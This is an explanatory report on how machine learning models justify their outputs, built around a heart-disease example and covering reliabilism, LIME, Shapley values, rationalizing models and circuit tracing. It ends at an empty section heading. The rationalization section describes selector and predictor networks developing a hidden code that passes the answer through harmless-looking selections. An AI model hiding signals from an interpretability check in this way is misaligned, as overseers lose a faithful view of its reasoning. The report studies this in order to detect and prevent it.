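# How machine learning models justify their outputs

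## What it means for a model to justify an answer

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Such models diagnose illnesses, score loan applications, answer questions and prove theorems, and many of them return an answer without any reason to accept it. A justification is anything provided with an output to supply such a reason, such as a highlighted patch of a scan, a few similar past cases, written reasoning, a cited document, a proof that another program can check, or an argument addressed to a judge. Some justifications concern whether the answer is true, others concern how the model arrived at it, and some are much easier for the recipient to test than others.

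One example is enough to show how these matters differ. Suppose a hospital runs a model on a patient's medical record and electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity), and the model returns "heart disease". The patient's doctor asks why she should believe it.

### An answer without a stated reason

Mathematically the model is a function, $f_\theta$, which turns an input $x$ into an output. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters: adjustable numbers, perhaps millions of them in a modest medical network and many billions in a large language model. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, describes the usual way of setting them for prediction tasks, supervised training. Developers collect pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the data on a past patient and $y_i$ is the diagnosis that a human labeller attached. A training program then adjusts the parameters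 step by step to shrink the average error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far an output lies from its label. Nothing in that sum refers to reasons. Two settings of the parameters that give the same outputs get the same score, even if one relies on the shape of the heartbeat and the other on which ward the recording came from.

When the function is simple, people can recover the reasons anyway. A linear risk score that adds points for age, smoking and blood pressure has one number per factor, and anyone can work through it by hand. Zerilli calls such a model fathomable. A long rule list is too big to hold in mind at once, but people can still inspect it piece by piece. They can't understand a deep network in either way, because the effect of each input depends on many others through many layers of non-linear steps. The doctor could see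 every multiplication inside it and still learn nothing about this patient's heart. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* argues that an expert can troubleshoot ChatGPT's code but cannot interpret its weights (parameters) or the billions of calculations that use them.

Examining the training data does little to explain a model's answer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity, where experts cannot say why an input led to an output, and training opacity, where they cannot say how the data led to the parameters. Tiny changes to the training set, even to the order of the examples, can alter the resulting model.

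MYCIN, a research system from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, as could other expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Neural networks can't do this because they compute their outputs from learned numerical parameters, not hand-written rules. A modern language model will write a paragraph of reasons on request, but that paragraph is another output of the same model, so a doctor can ask the same questions about it as about the diagnosis.

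### What an average leaves open

The developers might tell the doctor that the model is right 90% of the time on patients whose records weren't used in training. Suppose (the figures are invented) that they tested it on 1,000 people, 100 of whom had heart disease, and that it classified 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy correctly. It then flagged 90 sick people and 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of its positive answers were wrong. The doctor has received a positive answer, so the chance that it is right is 50%, despite the model's overall accuracy of 90%.

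Even the 50% describes a group. The doctor's patient is also a woman, aged 34, an endurance athlete, and the first person the hospital has recorded on a new machine, and the error rate may differ in each of those groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, and different classes give it different probabilities, as Hans Reichenbach stated in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, since one can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the sets one cares about. (A calibrated method's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out positive.) That is sound advice for someone setting hospital policy, but it helps the doctor less. Each narrower class holds fewer past patients to count, and even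 a very narrow class gives only a rate, so she needs evidence about this patient to judge whether the prediction is correct in this case.

### Support, influence and checkability

Evidence supports an answer if it makes the answer more likely to be true, whether or not the model used it. A factor influences an answer if changing that factor would change the output. A justification is checkable to the extent that its intended recipient can test it without trusting the model. People often confuse support, influence and checkability, partly because good human explanations tend to have all three, but a model's justification can have some without the others.

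An old scan might show a badly narrowed coronary artery. The scan supports the diagnosis, but it did not influence the output because the model never received it. If it is in another hospital's archive that the doctor cannot open, she cannot check it either. The output might instead depend on a faint electrical signature of the recording machine. In the hospital that supplied the training data, the cardiac ward used one brand of machine and the other wards used another, so the signature was correlated with disease. In the doctor's hospital, every ward uses the cardiac ward's brand, so the signature determines the output without supporting the diagnosis, and the doctor cannot see it. Finally, the report might cite the date of the recording. The doctor can easily confirm the date, but it has no bearing on the patient's heart or on the output.

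A network may also base its answer on a real sign of disease that is too subtle for any human eye. The sign supports the answer and influenced it, but the doctor still has nothing she can examine. Such cases may become common as models become better than people at reading certain signals.

A doctor can check whether the reasons a model gives support its answer, because she has the medical knowledge and access to the facts. Checking whether those reasons influenced the answer requires access to the model. Someone has to run it on a counterfactual input, a copy of the patient's data with one feature changed, and see whether the output changes. A doctor at the bedside can seldom do that. Research on automated fact-checking makes the same distinction. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) counts evidence as good if it helps to reach a correct verdict. It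 counts a justification, a term it uses more narrowly than this report does, as good if it reflects the model's reasoning accurately and is readable and plausible, even when the verdict is wrong.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations of a model's output are now commonly judged by their faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), drawing on earlier work, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. If a model based its diagnosis on a pattern left by the recording machine, the explanation "the trace shows signs of poor blood supply to the heart muscle" would be plausible but unfaithful. "The answer depends on the brand of the recorder" would be faithful, though it wouldn't persuade anyone that the diagnosis was right.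 This second explanation is more useful because a doctor who reads it would know to disregard the diagnosis.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also show why good results for users prove little about faithfulness. Imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. When the output is correct it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong it highlights random punctuation marks. Users are more easily convinced by the nicer-looking explanations, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet every highlight is false as an account of what the model relied on. (The highlights do support the answer, oddly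 enough, since a sensible-looking one makes a correct output more likely. They just have nothing to do with influence.)

Human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not have needed the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the reasons that would have been correct doesn't measure it either, since a wrong answer needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs. They urge researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample to refute it.

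### Explaining an answer and justifying it

Some philosophers think that pursuing faithful explanations is the wrong project for most decisions. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, begin by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

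Babic and colleagues argue that methods that explain a model after the fact are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* recounts an example Babic had used earlier to make this point, in which a judge denies parole and the clerk reports that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. Babic and colleagues would have people ask for normative reasons instead, as an American appeals court does. The court examines whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, not whether the judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police.

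This seems to contradict Jacovi and Goldberg, whose courtroom example treats unfaithfulness as the great danger, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what the recipient wants to do. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient has heart disease can use a good argument from any source, but one deciding whether to rely on the model again needs to know what influenced its answer, because a sound argument that played no part in that answer is no guide to the next one. Babic and colleagues are also concerned with more than truth. For a model that ranks patients for a kidney transplant, they mainly ask whether the resulting distribution of benefits and harms is morally acceptable, and a perfectly faithful account of the ranking could leave that open.

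### Why checking can be easier than finding

A doctor who could not have found an answer herself may still be able to confirm it. Similarly, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a fair amount of trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, regardless of who proposed the numbers or why.

A cardiologist can sometimes check a model's answer without knowing how the model found it. A 24-hour heart recording contains around 100,000 beats. If a model identifies eleven seconds of it as a dangerous rhythm, the cardiologist can look at those seconds and judge for herself. This is not possible when the model reports that the whole recording is normal. No short excerpt can show that every beat is normal, so she would have to go through the whole recording again or trust a person or system that already has.

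In computer science, a prover offers a justification and a verifier decides whether to accept it. A certificate is data that allow a simple and conclusive check. The check should be sound, meaning that wrong answers fail, and complete, meaning that right answers can pass. A diagnosis such as "This patient has heart disease" rarely comes with a certificate. The eleven seconds of recording establish that an abnormal rhythm occurred, but its cause is still a matter of judgement. The doctor therefore often still has to decide whether the model's track record is reason enough to accept the diagnosis.

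### Whether a good track record is enough

Reliabilists hold that an answer can be justified even if whoever gives it cannot explain how they reached it. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes reliabilism as the view that a belief's justification depends on whether a reliable process formed it. In Alvin Goldman's version, a reliable process is one that tends to yield true beliefs in the relevant circumstances (*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). The believer need not know how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman in which a novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert is justified, because the novice guessed, yet the expert could not explain the mental steps involved. Like the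 expert, a well-tested bird classifier can identify birds reliably without being able to explain how.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine and argue against relying on explanations. Suppose the hospital buys a second program that displays what the first one relied on. The doctor must now believe that the display is accurate, but the second program may be as opaque as the first, and checking it with a third would raise the same problem. Durán and Jongsma propose using evidence from outside the algorithm: tests against known solutions and clinical data, robustness checks, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert judgement. Medicine treats drugs in much the same way. Babic and colleagues point out that paracetamol has relieved pain for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works.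 Trust in the drug rests on trials and regulators.

The regress is a real problem for claims about what influenced an answer. It is a much weaker objection to evidence the doctor can check herself, since she can confirm the eleven seconds of abnormal rhythm without a second program. Durán and Jongsma also don't rule out transparency altogether. They call it unnecessary in one place and "necessary, although not sufficient" in another, as *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out.

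Véliz and colleagues put more emphasis on how reliability can change with time and place. In their example, an algorithm correctly learns that people living near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. After the factory closes, the risk fades, but the algorithm keeps recommending unnecessary surgery. Aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many algorithms change as new data arrive. Reliabilists can accommodate much of this. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers AI systems that are reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable when measured over all possible inputs, and proposes measuring reliability over a restricted range. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, leave their list of indicators open and would accept a measure of the model's uncertainty about a given output.

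Sophisticated reliabilists also distinguish reliability from accuracy. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán argues that the network's output still does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal category and nothing in established science ties it to facial traits. He therefore wants reliability to depend on fit with scientific knowledge and scrutiny by the wider community as well as technical performance. This lets reliabilism reject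 the classifier, but it makes justification depend partly on reasons that people can state and argue about. Those reasons concern the system as a whole, not the single output.

Critics also worry about beliefs that are true by luck. If someone looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14, their belief about the time is true, but few would call it knowledge. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that relying on a model that depends on the wrong features makes luck part of the process itself, and compares some of the resulting beliefs to beliefs based on bare statistics. The model that relies on which machine made the recording can be very accurate for as long as the machines stay where they are.

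The case for stated reasons is strongest when someone wants to object. Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism as an account of belief but deny that it can morally justify high-stakes decisions, because people must be able to contest those decisions and someone must answer for them. A risk score gives a prisoner no way to raise extenuating circumstances. The model may predict the re-arrest rate among 10,000 similar prisoners very well without giving any reason why this one would be re-arrested. A similar problem arises for the 34-year-old athlete, because hard training can alter an electrocardiogram in ways that resemble disease. If the justification is that the trace suggests a thickened heart wall, her doctor can reply that training may account for it and order an ultrasound, but the doctor has no premise to dispute if the justification is only that the model is right 90% of the time.

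Reliabilists answer that human experts don't meet this standard either. Durán and Jongsma observe that physicians use MRI scanners whose workings they could not fully explain, and take responsibility for the results. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* grants that the human brain is also a black box and that people readily invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. But it notes that one can talk with a human decision-maker and probe the points that matter to the person affected. The value of that conversation depends on whether the replies reflect the decision-maker's actual reasons, so the faithfulness problem applies to people too.

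The two sides agree more about what justifies an action than their titles suggest. Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable output can justify a physician's belief without justifying what she does next. If an algorithm reliably warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, one doctor will give antibiotics at once and another will wait for symptoms to spare the child the side effects, both for the sake of safety. Patients' values also matter. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, require that a treatment fit the patient's values and that the patient be able to see that it does. Véliz and colleagues fear that a recommendation of chemotherapy may hide a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. Durán and Jongsma had already discussed a similar worry in their original article, that algorithms may rank treatments by values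 the patient does not share. They blamed the lack of choice, not the opacity, and suggested that a system list several suitable treatments, with their risks, for doctor and patient to discuss. That would help, although the order of the list may hide the same judgement.

It is still disputed whose judgment should prevail when a doctor has examined a patient and thinks the model is wrong. Reliabilism seems to imply that the more reliable of the two should prevail, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory cannot yet settle such conflicts. Applying the rule requires error rates for both the doctor and the model on patients like this one, so someone must first decide which patients are similar enough to count.

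## Tracing an answer to parts of the input and of the network

A doctor who disagrees with a model can ask which parts of the patient's record its answer depended on. Most methods for finding out start by removing or altering part of the record to create a counterfactual input, then run the model again and measure how much the output changes. For instance, deleting the electrocardiogram might lower the predicted probability of heart disease from 0.80 to 0.20.

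When researchers delete an input, they have to put something in its place, because a network designed to take a blood pressure reading must receive some number. They may substitute an average, a blank, a grey patch or another patient's value, and the measured influence depends on which they choose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts methods that highlight words into families. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace individual words. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each word's numerical representation. Some researchers infer each word's importance from a network's attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others. LIME and Shapley values, probably the two best-known methods, vary many parts at once.

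### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box and approximates it near a single input. To explain why a classifier put a document in some category, LIME makes perhaps 5,000 copies of the document, each with a random set of words deleted, and records the classifier's output on every copy. It then looks for a linear formula $g$, with one number per word, whose total over the words present comes close to those outputs:

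$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is a copy of the document $x$ with some words removed, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, so the formula fits best close to $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ limits how many words may get a non-zero number, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. For images, the method greys out patches instead of deleting words.

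Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a diagnosis of flu, in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Their more telling example is a classifier that separates messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", a flaw that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

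The linear formula can fail in ways that more samples won't fix. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, because the tint is everywhere. If the model's output is far from linear even near the original input, no linear formula will match it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure how badly the formula fits on the sampled copies and show the user that figure. Small changes to an input can also produce different importances, which is partly why *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) did not use LIME. Speed depends on the model. In 2016, explaining one output of a 1,000-tree classifier took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one output of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

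### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features of an input under the name SHAP. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

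$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every possible order of adding the features.

With two features there are only two orders. Suppose the heart model uses an abnormal electrocardiogram and chest pain, with these (invented) outputs:

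| Features known | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Electrocardiogram only | 0.30 |
| Chest pain only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the electrocardiogram comes first, it adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If it comes second, it adds 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. Chest pain adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the starting figure of 0.10 and the answer of 0.80.

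Lundberg and Lee call that last property local accuracy. They add two more properties. A missing feature gets no credit, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features, its credit must not fall. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add them up, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME also adds up one number per feature, but its usual weighting of the samples gives numbers that differ from Shapley values, so it lacks at least one of the three properties. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values.

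Despite the uniqueness result, Shapley values don't fully describe a model. In the example, most of the effect comes from the two signs occurring together. A second model might give 0.50 for the electrocardiogram alone, 0.40 for chest pain alone and 0.80 for both. Its Shapley values are also 0.40 and 0.30, but the signs don't interact, since each adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The two models give different outputs for a patient with only one of the signs, so a doctor treating that patient would want to know which model she was using. Deleting features one at a time can also mislead when features combine. If either of two signs is enough for the answer, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

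In language, words often matter in combination. In an example from Sun, a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a passage of evidence, and the important feature is that the name appears in both. Scoring each word separately cannot express that match. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases, which produces many more numbers to compute and read.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. Twenty features have over a million subsets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known. Practical versions sample some of the subsets and often assume that the features are statistically independent.

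That assumption can change which inputs get the credit. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a recording came from the cardiac ward's brand of machine and 0 otherwise. The record also lists the ward, which the model ignores. Half the patients come from the cardiac ward, and ward and brand always go together. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, so learning that a patient is from the cardiac ward raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, just as learning the brand does. Ward and brand each get 0.25, even though the model uses only the brand. If one assumes independence instead, the brand gets the full 0.5 and the ward gets nothing, which correctly reflects their influence on the output. But the calculation then has to run the model on cardiac-ward patients recorded on the other brand of machine, and there are no such patients. This does no harm with a model this simple, but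 nobody knows whether we can learn much about a large network's behaviour on real patients from its behaviour on impossible ones.

### Models that select first and answer second

Some researchers build models that limit which parts of the input can affect the answer, instead of reconstructing influence afterwards. In a select-then-predict model, a selector network reads the whole text and picks out a few words or sentences, and a predictor network answers from those alone. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes the advantage as "certification of exclusion", meaning that whatever the selector left out cannot have contributed to the prediction, because the predictor never received it.

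Lei and colleagues proposed the original version in 2016. Its selector is trained without examples of good evidence. It tries out different selections, and training makes the ones that led the predictor to the right label more likely. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested this design on seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages. In one of them, FEVER, the task is to decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim. The jointly trained selector and predictor scored 0.72 on this task (an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and is 1 at best), but the selections scored 0.00 for overlap with the human markings. A pipeline whose selector had learned from the markings scored 0.88 on the task and 0.81 on overlap.

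Human markings are expensive, but restricting how much text the model can select can partly replace them. *Why do you think that?* (2020) made the model answer from a single sentence. Without any marked passages, it reached 0.90 on FEVER, with an overlap of 0.74. On film reviews, the same design scored only 0.53, close to guessing. Lei's design, which can pick words from anywhere, scored 0.92 on the reviews. One sentence can often settle a factual claim, but a reviewer's opinion probably seldom fits in one.

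Selections that bear no relation to the human markings can still lead to accurate answers, partly because the selector and predictor can develop a code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the simplest example. The selector determines the label from the full text, then picks the first word if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. The predictor can then give the right label every time based on which of the two it receives. Commas and full stops would work equally well as a code. The predictor is still guaranteed not to have used the excluded text, but the selector did use it, and the selected word conveys the selector's answer rather than the evidence for it.

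The paper shows a similar case on real text. A beer review called the beer "really cloudy" and said it looked "pretty gross", "like swamp water", with no head and no lacing. One version of the model classified beers from selections such as a full stop followed by "looks", then "no" and "no".

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* addresses this by adding a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. Training penalises the selector when this network predicts well. The first-word code leaves out "pretty gross", which reveals the label, so training penalises that code. With the third network, the selector chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the beer review. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) adds an opponent that selects words for the opposite label. The opponent can also select commas,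 so they no longer indicate the label. Words of praise remain informative because the opponent can find few of them in a negative review.

Neither idea has solved the problem. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports earlier arguments that some of the proposed remedies cannot rule out such codes, and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which these designs made poor selections when built from pretrained language models. Those poor selections would be expected if stronger networks are better at both guessing the label and reading a faint signal.

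### Predicting the evidence along with the risk

A highlighted stretch of electrocardiogram is of little use to a doctor who can't tell what is wrong with it. In *Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence*, Raghu, Guttag and colleagues (2021) built a model that reports medical quantities instead. It uses a heart patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure, heart rate and a few other routine values to estimate the risk of death within six months. It also estimates five quantities that aren't in the input, including cardiac output (how much blood the heart pumps per minute) and systemic vascular resistance (how much the blood vessels resist flow). Doctors use those two to choose treatments, but measuring them accurately requires an invasive procedure.

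To keep the estimates medically meaningful, Raghu and colleagues tied them to a standard equation of circulation, the two-element Windkessel model:

$$C\,\frac{dP}{dt}+\frac{P}{R}=I(t).$$

$P$ is blood pressure, $R$ is resistance, $C$ is the elasticity of the arteries and $I(t)$ is the flow of blood from the heart. During training, the five estimates had to reproduce the patient's actual blood pressure and heart rate through this equation and a simple formula for heart rate. They also had to be typical of patients with the predicted risk.

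The data covered 3,728 patients, of whom 9.7% died within six months. The model predicted death about as well as a similar network that gave no evidence, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.75. For patients whose cardiac output doctors had measured, it separated low from normal output with an F1 score of 0.78. It also reproduced blood pressure and heart rate closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both were among the inputs. In addition, the equation calculates average pressure as resistance times average flow, so errors in resistance and flow could cancel out and still give the right pressure.

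Raghu and colleagues call the five quantities supporting evidence rather than an explanation, because nothing guarantees that they caused the risk score. The doctor can still use them. One patient whom the model rated low-risk had a bad outcome, and both key estimates had been barely within the normal range, which might have prompted closer monitoring. A gradient-based method applied to the comparison network attributed a high-risk prediction partly to a heart rate of 80, which is normal and gives the doctor nothing to act on. The doctor should not treat agreement between the risk score and the evidence as independent confirmation, because the model was trained to make them agree and an error in one may affect the other. A direct measurement of cardiac output would be independent.

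### Scoring a highlight

Most models have no built-in selector, so someone has to test whether highlighted words really mattered. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its answer $j$ on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j.$$

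Suppose a model reads a referral letter and gives heart disease a probability of 0.90. A method highlights the words about chest pain on climbing stairs. Without those words the probability is 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only those words it is 0.82, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. Both scores are good. A high comprehensiveness score means that the prediction depended on the highlighted words, and a low sufficiency score, despite the name, means that those words were almost enough to produce it.

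Highlighting the entire letter would give a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so length has to be controlled. When a method ranks words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. They compared three methods and a random ranking on one classifier of film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human markings |
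|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

All the rows describe the same classifier, so the differences between them come from the explanation methods. Attention weights best matched the words that people had marked. LIME barely beat chance on that measure, but it found the words whose removal changed the output most. A reader who chose the method that best matched people's markings would therefore have picked the wrong one for learning what the classifier relied on. The removal test does favor LIME, though, because LIME also identifies important words by deleting words.

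The test is also flawed because a letter with its key phrases cut out, or a handful of phrases with no letter around them, is unlike anything in the training data, so part of a drop in probability may be due to the broken text. On a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency score was −0.079, meaning the model was on average more confident with fragments than with whole passages. Comparing with random deletions helps somewhat, because those break the text too. Retraining the model on shortened texts would make them part of its training data, but the scores would then describe a different model.

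### Interventions inside the network

In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić (2022) finds it somewhat contradictory to treat a model as a black box in order to understand it, although outside auditors may have no choice. Someone with full access can also change the model's activations, the numbers its internal units (neurons) produce while processing an input. Researchers set some activations to zero, to an average, or to their values on another input, then run the rest of the computation.

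Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used this to find which neurons make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by estimated influence and chose a group from the ranking. To test sufficiency, they set every neuron outside the group to its average and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. To test comprehensiveness, they set only the neurons in the group to their averages and checked whether that preference disappeared. These are the same two tests as before, applied to neurons instead of words. A group of about 200 neurons passed both almost perfectly.

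A list of neurons doesn't show what each one represents, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained a second set of units, called features, to imitate part of the network (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often label one by reading the passages that activate it most. The researchers trained up to 30 million features for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

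To explain one output, the researchers run the model on the prompt and note which features are active. They add correction terms wherever the features fail to reproduce the original computation. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. With these frozen, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product,

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

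where $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. The features and these influences form an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the output. It can have millions of connections, so a program prunes it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour. People then group related features by hand. The graph is still only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to suppress or activate a group of features in that model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

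*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a medical prompt about a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the other symptom a doctor should ask about if the doctor could ask about only one. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention.

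The graph still contained a group of features for pre-eclampsia. Its strongest input came from the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure and then those for the other symptoms. The group fed into features for further signs of pre-eclampsia, including the two in the model's answers. A weaker group represented diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause similar pain. Lindsey and colleagues showed that the unstated diagnosis influenced the answer by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features. The features for its other signs switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct diseases.

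The researchers chose this case because their method worked on it. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism. Another prompt described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure drew on his symptoms, but features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) were also active, with only weak input from anything in the prompt. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

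By design, the method freezes the attention patterns, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. The features also reproduce the original units imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a smaller model with features in place of the original units and no corrections, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but the two models can still compute them differently. A factor missing from the graph may therefore still have influenced the answer.

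Work in 2026 has mostly reduced the computation and labor that tracing requires. Arora and colleagues trace neurons directly, so they don't need to train a model to learn features. With a different way of estimating each neuron's influence, they reproduced another of Anthropic's cases, in which the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and gets to Austin by way of Texas. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model to group features, a task that can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, given to the small model Gemma-2-2B, their program found the intermediate state or country 97 times. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

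Other papers use these graphs to explain different things. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the output of probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators, though each graph explains only a single feature at one position and one generation step, not a whole image.

### Why influence does not make an answer right

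An irrelevant influence such as "Posting" is enough to make a reader distrust an answer, but an answer can still be wrong when the influence is sensible. The letter's scores of 0.55 and 0.08 show that the model relied on the words about chest pain on climbing stairs, which is a sensible thing to rely on. But this patient's pain may come from a strained muscle, or the model may give such pain twice the weight it deserves. Both scores would be the same if the diagnosis were wrong, because neither formula includes the true diagnosis.

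Tracing the steps inside the network doesn't remove this limit. Patel and colleagues found the right intermediate state or country even in cases where Gemma-2-2B named the wrong capital. Doubling the activity of the features for that state or country raised the probability of the correct answer, so the model had the right intermediate step but didn't use it enough. Someone who took the step's presence in the graph as a sign of sound reasoning would have accepted a false answer.

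## Evidence from training examples and similar cases

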